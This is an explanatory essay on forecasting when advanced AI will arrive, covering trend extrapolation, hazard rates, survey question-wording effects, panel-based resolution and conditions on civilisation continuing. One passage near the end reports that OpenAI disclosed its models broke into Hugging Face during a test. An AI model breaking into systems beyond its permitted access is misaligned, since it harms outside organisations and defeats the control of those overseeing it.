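Forecasters can now measure AI systems on real work, so recent models rely less on biology. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version relied on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The forecaster fits a growth curve to past horizons, decides what horizon an Automated Coder would have, and finds the date when the curve reaches it.

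Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a simple version of this calculation. If horizons double every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or growth by a factor of nearly 400, so an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by more than eight times as much.

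Two inputs are particularly uncertain. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and forecasters disagree about whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing the input for this acceleration could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. A simpler model makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

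In August 2026 the AI Futures Project responded to this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by adding two more ways to forecast the Automated Coder. The preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the part that grows is uplift minus 1. If it grows exponentially, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

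Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when we replace one of his inputs at a time with another value mentioned in the update.

| Inputs | Wait |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | 21 months |
| Uplift now is 1.2, not 2 | 33 months |
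| Uplift now is 1.04, not 2 | 44 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months |
| Uplift needed is 32, not 20 | 25 months |

The values for current uplift come from very different evidence. In an internal survey in April 2026, employees of the AI company Anthropic reported an average speed-up of four times, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Although the uplift values differ this much, the longest wait in the table is only about twice Kokotajlo's, whereas the acceleration input in the horizon method could move the date by 21 years.

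The other new method uses revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extrapolate the index, convert it into revenue and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company uses to serve customers rather than to develop new systems.

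To get a curve rather than a single date, the authors give a range for each input and run the model many times with different combinations of values. The probability that the milestone arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it does. Each author then decides how much weight to give each method and adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. For example, Brendan Halstead lowered his 70% for January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

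All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that influential models of this kind lack independent validation.

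A forecast of the Automated Coder, even a perfect one, covers only part of the path to transformative AI. Other parts of the model estimate how quickly automated coding leads to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, and these need their own assumptions. The authors also now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their curves don't account for governments or companies choosing to slow down.

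### Weighing whether present methods are enough

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to allow for the possibility that it stops short of the goal. A common way to do this is to use a mixture, which means making a separate forecast for each possibility and averaging them, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods, with more computing and steady improvement, are enough for transformative AI. If they are, she thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. If it needs some unknown new idea, she thinks the chance is 1% a year.

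| End of year | Probability it has arrived | If it hasn't, probability that present methods are enough | Hazard in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 2030 | 19% | 41% | 4.7% |
| 2040 | 45% | 21% | 2.9% |
| 2050 | 57% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 2080 | 71% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Her hazard falls from 5.5% to about 1%, although it doesn't fall in either forecast alone. If present methods were enough, transformative AI would probably have arrived within about a decade, so each year without it makes it less likely that they are enough. By 2050 she has nearly given up that view and expects progress at the slower rate.

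Her probabilities for 2030 and 2080 depend on different parts of the mixture. If she lowers the slower rate from 1% to 0.25% a year, about what Davidson's formula gives, her probability for 2030 falls only from 19% to 18%, but her probability for 2080 falls from 71% to 56%. Her forecast for 2030 depends mainly on whether present methods are enough and how fast they are improving. Two forecasters who agree on those questions could still give very different probabilities for 2080.

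Open Philanthropy's full version of Davidson's report applies a similar calculation to the past. He considers someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the lack of AGI would have reduced the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7% and raised the weight on 1/1000 to 56%. This lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

The starting weights are the weak point of a mixture because no data set supplies them. In her 2020 model, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the machine-learning methods of the time would work if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Half of the Cybernews respondents thought a fundamental breakthrough was still needed, and a forecaster who agrees with them could reasonably start well below 80%. If the starting weight in the example above were 25% instead of 50%, the probability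 for 2030 would be 12%.

### Checking the yearly hazards

Whatever method a forecaster uses, she can check the result by converting it into yearly hazards and asking whether she believes them. For example, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, gives transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by around 2040 and 60% by 2050. It also puts her 10% point at about 2026. She expected transformative AI earlier than before mainly because AI might only need to automate AI research, which would then speed up everything else. The table assumes a constant hazard within each period, starting from the end of 2022.

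| Period | Probability by end of period | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2027 to 2030 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 35% | 4.4% |
| 2037 to 2040 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 60% | 2.2% |

The hazard dips between 2027 and 2030, which looks odd because Cotra expected progress to be picking up then. One commenter noticed this and suggested 5% for 2026 instead of 10%, which would make the first two hazards 1.3% and 2.7% and remove the dip. Cotra had described her numbers as volatile, so a change of five percentage points was well within her uncertainty.

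The more serious oddity is that the hazard drops by almost two-thirds after 2040. Another commenter objected that Cotra's figures gave transformative AI a 23% chance in the four years before 2040 but, if it hadn't arrived by then, only a 20% chance in the next ten years. He expected the chance for the 2040s to be much higher than 20%.

Cotra replied that a period of high hazard followed by a period of lower hazard wasn't necessarily a mistake. Companies were able to increase their spending on training very quickly because they had started from a low level. By the 2040s they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and could not keep multiplying that amount, so the chance of success would grow more slowly. The mixture is a further reason for the slowdown, because, as she wrote in a footnote to the post, if her models turned out to be wrong, she would go back to simple priors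 and her probability would then climb very slowly.

This is a good defence of a falling hazard, but not of such a sudden fall. As the commenter replied, Cotra would have to be quite sure that spending would slow right around 2040. If it might slow in 2033 or 2048, averaging over the possible dates gives a gradual decline in the hazard. The forecast would need to change only slightly, since a hazard of 5% a year from 2037 to 2040 and 3.5% a year in the 2040s would give 47% by 2040 and 63% by 2050. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from rounding to the nearest five or ten per cent, which barely affects the cumulative probabilities but can change the hazards a great deal.

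The slowdown might also come much sooner than Cotra assumed. Redwood Research wrote in 2025 that growth in computing would probably begin to slow in about four years. If so, the same argument puts the highest hazards around 2030 rather than just before 2040, so a forecast for 2030 depends more on the exact timing.

Cotra has since given earlier dates, but for a capability milestone weaker than transformative AI. In an online comment, she gave that milestone a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. This implies a chance of roughly 10 to 13% in each year between those dates, if the milestone hasn't already been reached. If she had kept her 2022 curve and only ruled out the years up to 2026, she would now give transformative AI about a 6% chance by 2030.

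## Does the form of the question change the answer?

A forecaster who works from a model can read the probability for any year off a curve. Most survey respondents have no such curve ready and work out an answer when they see the question, so two questions about the same belief can produce different numbers.

ESPAI randomised its question wording, so we can measure how answers differ between fixed-years questions, which ask for a probability, and fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for a number of years. Someone with a settled probability curve would give points on the same curve either way.

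### The 2023 results

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the medians of respondents' 2023 answers before any curve fitting.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
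| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

For each event, these medians should lie on one curve. If the median respondent reaches 50% at 20 years, then half the group reaches 50% by that time, so the median probability for 20 years should also be 50%. The forms were assigned at random, so the two halves should hold similar beliefs. But respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI at only 30% within 20 years. Their median took twice as long to reach both 10% (ten years rather than five) and 50% (40 years rather than 20).

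Respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI in both forms of the question. The two halves nearly agree on when the chance of FAOL reaches 10%, with a median of 40 years among respondents who named years and 50 among those who gave probabilities, but they diverge after that. If we assume a constant hazard between the medians, the respondents who named years imply a 26% chance of FAOL within 50 years, while the others gave 10%.

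Under the same assumption, the answers of respondents who named years imply about a 17% chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 and more than 90% by the end of 2080. The answers of those who gave probabilities imply about 7% by 2030 and, if the same hazard continues beyond the last date in the question, about 62% by 2080. Individuals disagreed by far more than this, with the middle 70% of answers for HLMI within 20 years running from 4% to 75%. Those individuals may have had different reasons for their views, but the gap between the two halves comes only from the form of the question.

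The gap also appears for events that are easier to picture. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 was 50%. Among those who instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% for HLMI after 17 years among respondents who named years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities. They gave the two question forms equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. The well-known median year of 2047 therefore comes from combining a result of about 2040 with one of about 2057.

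### Do other surveys show the same gap?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, reports a difference between the two forms in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Its regression for HLMI controls for respondents' region, seniority, gender and citations, and gives a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the wait for respondents who named years. Their waits were therefore 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71) than those of respondents asked in the other form. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

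A separate survey in 2019 asked about an easier event, in which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that naming years made the predicted waits 57% shorter. But their coefficient of −0.570 is also on a logarithmic scale, so the waits were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested.

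Grace and colleagues say that in the 2022 survey, too, respondents who gave probabilities made later forecasts. For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives only the combined dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the gap persisted.

The 2016 and 2019 results are individually weak, but combined with those from 2022 and 2023, they are unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons between surveys can still be informative if the mix of question forms stays the same. Grace and colleagues point out that even the 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year wait in 2022, so the change of form can't explain why forecasts moved earlier.

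### Why might the answers differ?

Nobody has established the cause, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research. Psychologists have studied several effects that might contribute.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared two forms of question. They asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a particular side of each value. Another group saw those values and estimated the odds. Their median answer was only 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people giving odds start from the value in the question, or from even odds, and don't move far enough away.

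If respondents who gave probabilities started from even odds, that could explain their later HLMI forecasts but not their earlier ones. They gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the answers of respondents who named years imply about 83%. Starting from even odds should also have raised their probability for ten years, but they gave 10%, lower than the 26% implied by the answers that named years.

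Respondents might instead anchor on the dates in the question. Someone with no firm view may read "10, 20 and 40 years" as a hint about when experts expect the event. The FAOL answers are evidence against this as a general explanation. The latest date in that question was 50 years away, while respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% said 70 years. Anchoring on the dates should therefore have made the forecasts earlier, but they were later. The organisers could test for anchoring by asking some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, then comparing their probabilities for 20 years.

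Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea, a habit Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). It can affect fixed-years questions but not fixed-probabilities ones, which ask for a year. This may partly explain why the median for HLMI within 40 years is exactly 50%. At 10 and 20 years, though, the median is below 50%, so any such answers could only raise it and narrow the gap between the two forms.

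Nearly all the medians are multiples of five or ten, a clear sign of rounding. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied the same habit in a large American survey of older people. Rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by at most five percentage points, so it can't produce a gap of twenty points at 20 years. It matters more for small probabilities. At least half the respondents gave FAOL exactly a 0% chance within ten years, and many presumably meant "very unlikely" rather than "impossible".

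The scale on which people answer can greatly change their estimates of small probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Connacher Murphy of the Institute replied that the problem was with measuring very low probabilities, not with wording in general. That seems right for 2080, where few forecasters give tiny numbers. But anyone who thinks transformative AI by 2030 is very unlikely has to choose between 1%, 0.1% and less, and a percentage scale does little to help them choose.

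The two forms also give doubters different options. Respondents who name a year for 90% have to accept that the probability will eventually get that high, while those who give probabilities can write 40% for the last date and say nothing about what follows. In ESPAI, doubters who had to name a year could type an enormous number, and some evidently did, since the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Others may have given an ordinary date that they didn't really believe. Such answers would make the later part of the curve rise too quickly among respondents who named years, but they don't obviously explain why those respondents reach 10% five years sooner. None of these effects explains the whole gap, so several probably contribute.

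### Letting a panel's opinion settle the question

Some forecasts are hard to score because, even after the date has passed, people may disagree about what happened. One solution, called intersubjective resolution, is to ask forecasters to predict how a panel will vote on the question. When the date comes, the panel votes, and researchers score the forecasts against the result.

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included a question of this kind about the end of 2030. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario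 as the best match for AI progress. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Institute's report originally presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario.

Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and gave the example of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano has erupted since the survey, the true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, because nearly all of them will agree. So two people with almost the same beliefs, one giving an eruption a 51% chance and the other 49%, might answer 100% and 0%.

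The best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the size of the error, a forecaster does best to give the median outcome, which is 100% for someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance. If the penalty is the square of the error, she does best to give the mean, which is 51%. LEAP used squared errors, according to titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. Under that rule, the best answer would equal the forecaster's probability if the panel always voted unanimously and correctly. In general,

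best answer = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is her probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b is the share she expects to choose it if progress isn't rapid. In an example based on titotal's numbers, p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, so her answer should be about 36%. Most of the excess comes from panelists who choose "rapid" when progress isn't.

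A reader of the survey has to infer the belief from the answer. This table shows what an answer of 23% would imply under different views of the panel.

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

LEAP didn't ask panelists for the values in the first two columns, so nobody can recover their probabilities from their answers. Even the formula assumes that they answered the question as written and worked out the best response to the scoring rule, which is a lot to expect in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one respondent, the forecaster David Mathers, later said he had misread the question. A footnote in the report described another quantity,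 the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. As titotal argues, if the people who wrote the report mixed up these quantities, many respondents probably did too.

Bouchard had first raised a simpler problem with the 23%. Respondents were judging which of three scenarios would be the best match, so "rapid" could be the best match even if much of that scenario didn't happen. Murphy accepted this and promised to add the qualification, but at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. After further discussion with titotal, the Institute changed the report in three places. By 2 December 2025, the report stated that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording corrected the description of the result but couldn't show which question each respondent had answered.

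The Institute had good reasons for using a panel. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If Bob is asked to predict his colleagues' votes, researchers can score and reward his prediction separately from his own opinion. But titotal replied that a single question can't separate the prediction from the opinion. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal recommended asking panelists directly for their probability of each scenario and adding questions about the panel's vote for scoring. The Institute said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the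 report.

Bouchard originally complained that the slow scenario already included a great deal of progress and that there was no option for less, which might have led respondents to treat it as a minimum. Murphy answered that "best match" covers slower futures as well, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Everyone saw the same scenarios, so the results can't show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers. To find out, the Institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set, as ESPAI does with its two forms of question.

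### Eliciting one person's numbers for 2030 and 2080

Surveys average the answers to the two forms of the question because the organisers can't go back and ask each respondent which answer she stands by, but in an interview we can. Suppose that at the end of 2026 we want an engineer's probabilities for HLMI.

1. Fix the event. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975), suggest imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future. If she would have to ask what we mean before answering, the question isn't ready. We therefore give the engineer ESPAI's definition of HLMI, specify the end of 2030 and the end of 2080, and say whether she should assume that no catastrophe intervenes. We ask for her own probability and not for a prediction of what other people will think.

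2. Ask for the extremes first. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein recommend this because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The engineer names the earliest and latest years that she finds believable, and then describes how HLMI could come sooner or later still. We also ask for her probability that it never comes. She says 15%.

3. Ask both ways round. She names 2031 for a 10% chance, 2045 for 50% and 2080 for 90%. After some unrelated questions, she gives a 4% chance by 2030 and 70% by 2080. The ESPAI results are a good reason to expect such a conflict, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiment is another. If she gives a very small probability, we also put it to her as "1 in X". For her 4%, that is 1 in 25.

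4. Draw the curve. Anthony O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes interviews in which a facilitator fits a curve to an expert's judgements and shows it to her. ESPAI respondents never see theirs. Adamczewski gives the example of one who put 90% on an event within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A drawing also exposes simpler mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had to discard 12 responses in which the probabilities didn't rise with time, which the respondents would probably have noticed on a graph.

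5. Show the implied hazard. This check is particularly useful for forecasts of dates, and it was how the commenters on Cotra's 2022 forecast found the sudden drop after 2040. When the engineer names years, her hazard is about 2% a year until 2031, 4% until 2045 and then 4.5% until 2080. When she gives probabilities, it is 1% a year until 2030 and 2.3% after that. We ask which yearly chances she actually believes.

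6. Let her revise. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein end their interviews by checking whether the expert really believes the result, and they go back to earlier steps if she doesn't. The engineer notices that 90% by 2080 contradicts her 15% for "never", so she withdraws it. She keeps 2045 as her median year and settles on 6% by 2030 and 75% by 2080.

| | When she names years | When she gives probabilities | After revision |
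|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2030 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| By end of 2045 | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| By end of 2080 | 90% | 70% | 75% |

The 8% and the 32% are interpolated between the points she gave, assuming a constant hazard between them. Her revised numbers imply a hazard of about 1.5% a year until 2030, 4% until 2045 and 2% until 2080. The fall after 2045 makes sense for someone who thinks HLMI may never come. We should keep her original answers along with the revised ones, because the gap between them shows how firmly she holds her final numbers. Her first answers for 2030 differed by a factor of two, so we shouldn't read much into the difference between her 6% and someone else's 8%.

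## Why are forecasts conditioned on civilisation continuing?

Before asking the engineer for her numbers, we had to tell her whether to assume that no catastrophe intervenes. Many survey organisers include a continuity clause, an instruction to assume that no major disruption stops science or civilisation. A respondent who follows it ignores futures in which a nuclear war or a pandemic ends research.

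### How the clause got its wording

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked people at a conference when they expected human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The survey defined this as a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance of such a machine fell between 2040 and 2080.

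Müller and Bostrom changed the wording in their poll of 2012 and 2013, telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes more futures than the 2011 clause, which ruled out only global catastrophes that halted progress. The 29 respondents from the list of most cited AI authors gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance, ten years later than the median for the whole poll.

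ESPAI uses Müller and Bostrom's sentence word for word. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) places it directly above each form of the HLMI question but omits it from the questions about full automation of labour (FAOL), single occupations and narrower tasks such as folding laundry.

| Question | Condition | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth anniversary conference, 2006 | None | 123 | 100 said more than 50 years, or never |
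| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 35 | 50% by 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Science continues without major negative disruption | 170 | 50% by 2040 |
| ESPAI on HLMI, 2023 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 1,714 | 50% by 2047 |
| ESPAI on FAOL, 2023 | None | 774 | 50% by 2116 |

Without the clause, an answer of "never" is ambiguous. A participant in 2006 might have chosen it because they thought no machine could ever simulate human intelligence, or because they expected civilisation to collapse first. The 2006 question asked for the earliest possible date, which probably encouraged people to imagine smooth progress, but nobody can check this from the answers. In the 2011 poll, two respondents implied that human-level machine intelligence would never arrive. If they followed the clause, they meant that it would not arrive even if no catastrophe stopped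 the research.

### The case for the clause

AI researchers' work doesn't help them estimate the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic before 2080. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. Without the condition that civilisation continues, each forecast would combine a judgement about AI, which the respondent is qualified to make, with one about catastrophes, which she isn't, and a reader who saw only the final number couldn't separate them.

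The clause also prevents disagreements about war from looking like disagreements about AI. Suppose two engineers agree on every technical question and would both expect HLMI by about 2050 in a peaceful world, but one thinks a nuclear war is quite likely before then. They will give different answers if a survey asks for unconditional probabilities, which count every possible future, but should give the same answer if it includes the clause.

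A survey taken during an international crisis might produce later dates than one taken in a calmer year, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Müller and Bostrom tried to phrase their questions so that readers could compare the answers with earlier polls. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes its direct question about HLMI as very similar to theirs. AI Impacts has also kept ESPAI's questions almost identical from round to round.

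The main objection to conditioning on civilisation continuing is that planners need the unconditional probability, since a government must also plan for futures in which something goes badly wrong. How much this matters depends on the decision. A pension fund choosing between two investments can mostly ignore the possibility of collapse if both would then be worthless. But a government dividing its budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness has to consider it, because the pandemic money is most useful in the futures that the condition excludes.

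Planners can calculate the unconditional probability by combining two estimates. AI researchers estimate when transformative AI would arrive if nothing disrupted their work, and people who study war and pandemics estimate the chance of disruption. This is better than asking AI researchers for both at once, provided the two groups mean the same thing by disruption.

The planner also has to know that the AI forecast is conditional, which is easily missed. The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper gives the HLMI dates with the words "if science continues undisrupted". But Portfolio describes the 2024 question and its result, 2042, without mentioning the condition. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written for decision-makers, also omits it when giving 2047 as the survey's date for HLMI. A planner who takes the date from either source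 has no reason to correct it.

### What counts as a major negative disruption?

Neither Müller and Bostrom's question nor ESPAI's defines "major negative disruption". The table shows how a respondent might treat five events under that wording, under the 2011 clause, and under the AI Futures Project's assumption that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. "Count" means the respondent should include futures with that event in her forecast, and "leave out" means she should ignore them.

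| Event | No global catastrophe halts progress | No major negative disruption | As fast as technically feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war ends advanced research | Leave out | Leave out | Unclear |
| A war over Taiwan cuts off advanced chips for years | Probably count | Unclear | Unclear |
| An ordinary recession | Count | Probably count | Unclear |
| One company pauses training for two weeks | Count | Count | Leave out |
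| Governments agree to slow AI down for ten years | Count | Unclear | Leave out |

Most respondents would probably count an ordinary recession as meeting the condition, since science has continued through many of them. But a recession that cut investment in AI for several years could delay HLMI considerably while hardly affecting the rest of science. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could do the same on a larger scale. AI companies might lose years of progress while biologists and physicists elsewhere carried on working. The clause refers to "human scientific activity" in general, so on a literal reading such a setback might not count as a disruption.

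It's unclear whether the COVID-19 pandemic broke this condition. It closed laboratories around the world in 2020, which many scientists would call a major negative disruption, yet AI companies kept training larger systems. If the pandemic did break the condition, then strictly speaking, nobody can score the forecasts that Müller and Bostrom collected for later years, because those forecasts apply only to a world without such a disruption. If it didn't, respondents should account for similar pandemics in their forecasts today.

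### Slowing down on purpose

Deliberate slowdowns are harder to classify than disasters, and they have become a practical concern. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, according to the Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development. Alliancy reports that nearly 40% of respondents in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow progress on the most powerful models, and another 15.7% favoured a temporary suspension.

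Forecasters can disagree about which disruptions are "negative". A researcher who wants a slowdown presumably thinks it would do good, so she wouldn't call it a negative disruption and would include the possibility in her forecast. A colleague who thinks it would be a disaster would leave it out. They could agree on how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last, and still give different probabilities for 2030.

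The length of the slowdown matters too, particularly for near dates. At the end of 2026, four years remain until the end of 2030. If a company stops training its largest models for two weeks after a safety incident, it loses about 1% of that time, and its competitors may lose none. If every leading company stopped for a year, they would lose a quarter of it, but less than 2% of the time until the end of 2080. A reader of a forecast for 2030 therefore needs to know what the forecaster assumed about even fairly short slowdowns. For 2080, assumptions about collapse or a lasting ban matter more.

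The AI Futures Project's assumption is clearer about slowdowns, because it excludes all of them. That suits someone deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what would happen if nobody did. Portfolio writes that the expected date of HLMI matters because it determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems. If the forecast already included a ten-year delay imposed by regulators, they might conclude that they had plenty of time and not act.

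The assumption is less suitable for an investor in data centres, who wants to know what will actually happen, including any regulation. Taken literally, it also excludes ordinary commercial choices, such as using computing power to serve customers instead of training new systems. Forecasts made under it should therefore give somewhat earlier dates than forecasts that assume only that there will be no ban.

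A ban would also affect ESPAI's two main events differently. The HLMI question is about when HLMI will exist, whereas FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built". If governments allowed research but banned building the final system, FAOL could be reached without HLMI existing. The instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption doesn't remove this difference, because building a system is a separate step from adopting it.

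For narrower tasks, AI Impacts instead defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, within a year, build a system that does it "if they chose to". Respondents should ignore whether the lab would choose to, so a lab's decision not to build a system it could build doesn't affect their forecasts. Earlier choices can still affect them, since a lab that had cut back its research for ten years might be unable to build the system within a year even if it wanted to.

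One participant in the 2011 poll seems to have noticed the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a milestone after which human-level machine intelligence would follow within five years. The participant's answer included a computer emulation of a monkey's whole brain "without legal regulation in place", a condition that wasn't in the question.

### Disruption caused by AI itself

The clause doesn't limit what may cause the disruption, so read literally, it also excludes disasters caused by AI, which could happen before HLMI exists. Alliancy reports that 37.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll saw malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or developing biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that shut down most research in 2029, a respondent who follows the clause would have to leave that future out.

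Such disasters are probably more likely in futures where AI advances quickly. A respondent who excludes them therefore removes a disproportionate number of futures in which HLMI was close, which lowers her probability for HLMI. The clause can separate technical difficulty from the risk of collapse fairly well when the threat is an asteroid, but less well when faster technical progress makes a collapse more likely.

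Fast early progress in AI may also make people more likely to slow it down deliberately. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei's call for slower development came less than two months later. If such incidents lead governments or companies to slow down, a forecaster who excludes all futures with slowdowns could discard many of those in which early progress was fastest.

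The word "human" also creates a smaller difficulty. If AI takes over most research before HLMI arrives, human scientific activity may decline while science speeds up. Müller and Bostrom presumably didn't mean to exclude that case, but a very literal reader might wonder whether they did.

### How long does civilisation have to last?

Suppose HLMI arrives in 2040 and causes a catastrophe in 2050 that ends scientific research. A respondent giving a probability for 2080 should count this future as one in which HLMI came in time if she assumes only that science continues until HLMI arrives. If she assumes that science continues until 2080, she should leave it out of her forecast.

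In the 2024 round of ESPAI, according to Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A respondent with this view who assumes that science continues until 2080 has to discard some futures in which HLMI arrives early, because it has more time to do damage in them. The more dangerous she thinks HLMI is, the more of these futures she discards.

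This could even make her probability for 2080 lower than her probability for 2050. That would be incoherent if both had the same condition, but here one is conditional on undisturbed science until 2050 and the other on undisturbed science until 2080. The two numbers would therefore not be points on the same cumulative distribution. Assuming that science continues until HLMI arrives avoids this, because the condition is the same for every date.

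The form of the question may affect which assumption people make. A respondent who names the year when the probability reaches 90% isn't given an end date, so she is more likely to think about the period before HLMI arrives. Someone who gives the chance that HLMI exists in 40 years may imagine 40 undisturbed years. The organisers could remove the ambiguity by asking everyone to assume that nothing stops AI research before HLMI exists.

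### Do respondents follow the instruction?

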